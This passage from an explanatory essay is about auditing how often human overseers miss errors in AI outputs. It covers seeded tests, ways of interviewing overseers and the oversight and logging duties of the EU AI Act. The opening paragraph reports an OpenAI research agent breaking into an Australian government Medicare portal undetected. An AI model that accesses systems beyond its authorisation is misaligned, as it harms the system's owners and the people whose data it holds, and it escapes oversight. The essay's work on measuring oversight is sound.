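Somebody also has to search a log for errors, and an AI system can produce records faster than people can read them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal in June 2026, and that the company had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI notified the government on 10 September,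 and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an investigation will examine why the government's own systems had not detected the breach.

Logs are most useful to an auditor when the locations of some errors are already known. The table, which uses invented numbers, groups the 15 misses from the seeded test by how far the overseer got.

| What the log shows | Misses | What it suggests |
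|---|---|---|
| She never opened the output | 4 | Too little time, or a habit of approving in bulk |
| She opened the output but not the record that contradicted it | 6 | She didn't know what to check, or the record was hard to reach |
| She had the contradiction on her screen and approved the output | 5 | Several explanations remain |

In the last five cases, the overseer may not have looked at the contradiction, may have looked at it without understanding it, may have noticed it and then forgotten, or may have noticed it and decided to say nothing. No log can show which of these happened, so at this point it makes sense to ask her.

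### What to ask the overseers

Like hospital staff who report a medication error, overseers know things that a record omits. They can describe what they were trying to do, which alarm they have learned to ignore and what made a faulty output look convincing. These explanations can be useful even if they are incomplete, because each one gives an auditor something to check.

Overseers' ratings of their own confidence or thoroughness, given at the moment of decision, may also help, but the auditor should first test them using planted errors. Suppose the overseers gave low confidence to ten of the 15 planted errors they missed and to 20% of the sound outputs they passed. Rechecking only the low-confidence outputs would then find two-thirds of the misses with about a fifth of the work of rechecking every output they passed.

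People sometimes estimate how many errors remain better than the Boggle players did. When 30 professional software engineers estimated the number of defects in material they had inspected, the median relative error was zero, and using their estimates to decide whether to reinspect worked better than never reinspecting. A median of zero means that overestimates and underestimates balanced, so individual engineers could still have been far off. Even so, the result is a reason to collect such estimates, especially from people who do the same kind of checking every day, and score them against a seeded test.

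The wording and order of questions affect how reliable the answers are. The table gives some common questions for a programmer who approved the faulty refund code, with alternatives.

| Instead of asking | Ask | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Did you notice anything unusual?" | "Does this code subtract refunds or ignore them?" | A choice between two answers reduces the bias towards "no" |
| "Did you check it thoroughly?" | "Which examples did you run, and what did each one show?" | The log can confirm or contradict the answer |
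| "What did you miss?" | "Out of 100 defects like these, how many would you expect to miss?" | She can estimate a rate without being able to name the defects |
| "Why didn't you report it?" | "Had you seen this total before today? If so, what did you make of it?" | The first wording assumes that she noticed |

The overseer has to choose between the two answers before anyone tells her that the code was faulty, and the results are informative only across many overseers or many errors. The auditor should also ask some of the same questions of people whose work contained no planted error, as Nartker and colleagues did in their control trials.

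If the screen was recorded, the auditor should take down the overseer's unaided account before replaying the recording, as with fire commanders' helmet-camera footage. The auditor can then compare both this account and the one the overseer gives with the help of the recording against the log.

Finally, someone who can dismiss the overseer is a poor choice of interviewer. Airports use projected threats both to measure detection and to decide who must retrain, so officers have a reason to want a good score as well as a safe checkpoint. A company could separate these purposes by giving managers the team's miss rates and sharing individual interviews only with the auditor. Overseers might then be more willing to admit that they noticed an error and let it go.

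### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's articles on oversight, deployers' duties and logs for high-risk systems do not require anyone to measure how many errors overseers miss.

*Article 14*, as the European Commission publishes it, is mainly about design. Providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, must build them so that people can oversee their use effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, detect anomalies, interpret its outputs, override them and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output.

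A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the organisation using the system acts on it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. Two separate verdicts on every match would give an auditor the data needed to study overlap, provided that each person records a verdict before talking to the other, but the article doesn't mention this use.

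*Article 26*, also published by the European Commission, sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that use these systems. They must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. They must also monitor the system, report serious incidents, and keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The monitoring duty covers the AI system, not the people overseeing it. Six months may also be too short for an audit, because a deployer that discovers an error after eight months could already have deleted the record of who approved it.

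*Article 12*, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events that help identify risks and monitor the system's operation. It specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must identify the people who verified a result. For other high-risk systems, a log could satisfy the article's general wording without showing which outputs an overseer opened or how long she spent on them.

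None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, set new start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that existing EU safety laws cover. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

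A regulator could argue that Article 14 implicitly requires some measurement, because nobody can show that oversight is effective without knowing what it catches. The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) supports this reading of "effective", though it does not claim to interpret the law. It defines effective oversight as having a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, and warns against assuming that operators will inevitably detect anomalies. A provider could reply that the article concerns what the system's design enables overseers to do, and that how well they do it depends on the deployer's staffing and training.

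The wording on automation bias leaves a similar gap. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of the bias and divides responsibility for mitigating it unevenly between providers and deployers. An overseer can know that people trust AI systems too much and still pass a faulty output she has no particular reason to doubt. The amended Act directs the Commission to issue guidelines on applying all three articles. The Commission could use those guidelines to ask deployers for a miss rate from a seeded test.
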